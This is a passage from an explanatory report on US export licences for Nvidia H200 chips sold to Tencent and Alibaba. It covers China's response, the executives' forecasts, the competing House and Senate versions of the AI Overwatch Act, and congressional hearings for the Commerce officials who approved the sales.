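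American policy is also somewhat inconsistent. A data centre in Malaysia needs permission to rent 758 H200s to Alibaba, while Alibaba already has permission to receive 75,000 in China, where American officials would find them much harder to inspect. The administration can defend the difference by citing the 25% duty and the licence conditions, neither of which covered ordinary rentals. But anyone who accepts the argument for the November rule has good reason to question the direct sales too.

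China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures to protect the country's "sovereignty, security, and development interests" but didn't specify any. Losing rented chips under the rule makes the H200s in Hong Kong more useful, but it also confirms that relying on American technology is risky. Beijing could ease the shortage without giving up its policy by approving more H200s for training only, as it did on a small scale in the summer.

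### What Tencent and Alibaba told investors

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that the new restrictions would set back companies across China and could slow development of next-generation AI models in the short term.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the restrictions would affect its long-term data-centre construction in China and abroad. Alibaba might lower its 20-gigawatt target for data-centre capacity, which would reduce its planned spending. Both claims come from HeadTopics, a news aggregator that wrongly puts the buyers on the Entity List, so they are less certain than Lau's warning.

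All 75,000 H200s covered by the licence would need about 112.5 megawatts, or 0.6% of Alibaba's 20-gigawatt target. Even full delivery would therefore do little to help Alibaba meet it.

Both companies expect Chinese chipmakers to produce advanced AI chips at scale in 2027 or 2028. Wu said Alibaba would make its largest investments in AI infrastructure once those suppliers were ready. The companies' forecast may be optimistic, since they want to reassure investors, but it roughly fits Huawei's plan to overtake the H200 with the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027.

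If the forecast is right, the licences are worth most over the next year or two. An H200 that arrives in early 2027 would help Tencent or Alibaba through a shortage, but one delivered in 2029 would probably compete with better Chinese chips. The licences could lose most of their commercial value before they expire.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress could end the licences sooner. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The bill, introduced by the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, would treat exports of AI chips somewhat like arms sales.

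The bill sets two performance thresholds. It would require a licence for chips above the lower one and ban exports of chips above the higher one to China and other countries of concern. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced a stricter bill in December 2025 that would also ban H200 sales, according to Roll Call.

*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the licence. Under that procedure, a licence could go ahead if Congress did nothing, but MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* reports that two committees would have to approve each licence.

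Congress has limited power to block licences, because a joint resolution needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales, and the Senate failed to override him. He could also veto a resolution against a chip sale that he had personally approved.

Another part of the bill threatens Tencent and Alibaba more. CNBC, quoted by MS NOW, reports that it would revoke existing licences and ban such sales until the administration submitted a national security strategy on AI exports. Congress would not need to pass a separate resolution against each licence.

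### Two versions with the same name

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, put his own AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July. This version could affect existing licences very differently, because the provisions described in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) include neither the 30-day review nor the revocation of licences.

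| | House bill (Mast) | Senate version (Banks) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing licences | Revoked | No revocation among the listed provisions |
| New licences for older chips | Congress gets 30 days to block certain licences | Commerce must first certify that sales won't reduce US supply, break rules on users or allow unauthorised remote access |
| Most advanced chips | Banned for countries of concern | Existing ban extended for 18 months |
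| Progress | Approved by committee in January | Added to the Senate defence bill in July |

Banks presented his version as a way to write the administration's current controls, including the H200 rule, into law. That would probably leave Tencent's and Alibaba's existing licences in place but make new ones harder to get. Mast's version would cancel their existing licences.

According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, while the Senate's version had cleared the Armed Services Committee. On 23 November a proposed Senate amendment still contained a ban on exporting some of the most powerful chips to China. The House bill had no comparable restrictions. Negotiators from the two chambers would have to agree on a final text, which legislators hoped to pass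 by the end of the year.

The defence bill is the most promising route because a president is less likely to veto it over one provision. But getting a chip provision into one chamber's bill does not guarantee that it will become law. In 2025, after Huang had met Trump, negotiators working on the final defence bill dropped a measure to give American buyers priority.

The politics were less favourable to Nvidia this time. The Business Times' opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says the Republican leaders of both chambers expected new restrictions. It argues that Republicans have a reason to act before Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. The Democratic leaders also wanted action, and Senate leader Chuck Schumer cited Huang's reinstatement as a reason.

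### The officials who approved the sales

Mast's committee also asked Jeffrey Kessler, who is responsible for the licences as head of BIS, to testify on 3 December. The date was still unconfirmed at the start of the month, and no published account shows that he appeared.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee and then withdrew. IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick* reports that Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, threatened to subpoena him, and that about an hour later, on 1 December, the White House confirmed Lutnick would testify at a rescheduled hearing. Press reports gave the hearing date as 10 December. Senators were expected to ask about the approvals and the safeguards attached to the licences.

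Commerce may also be losing influence over chip policy inside the administration. BIS announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency's own regulation. Three days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that several departments had wanted restrictions on Megaspeed for months, and had pointed out that Commerce was responsible for the process. If those departments gain more say over direct sales, BIS could tighten or revoke the licences without waiting for Congress. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, have already called for a national security review of Nvidia's China licences.
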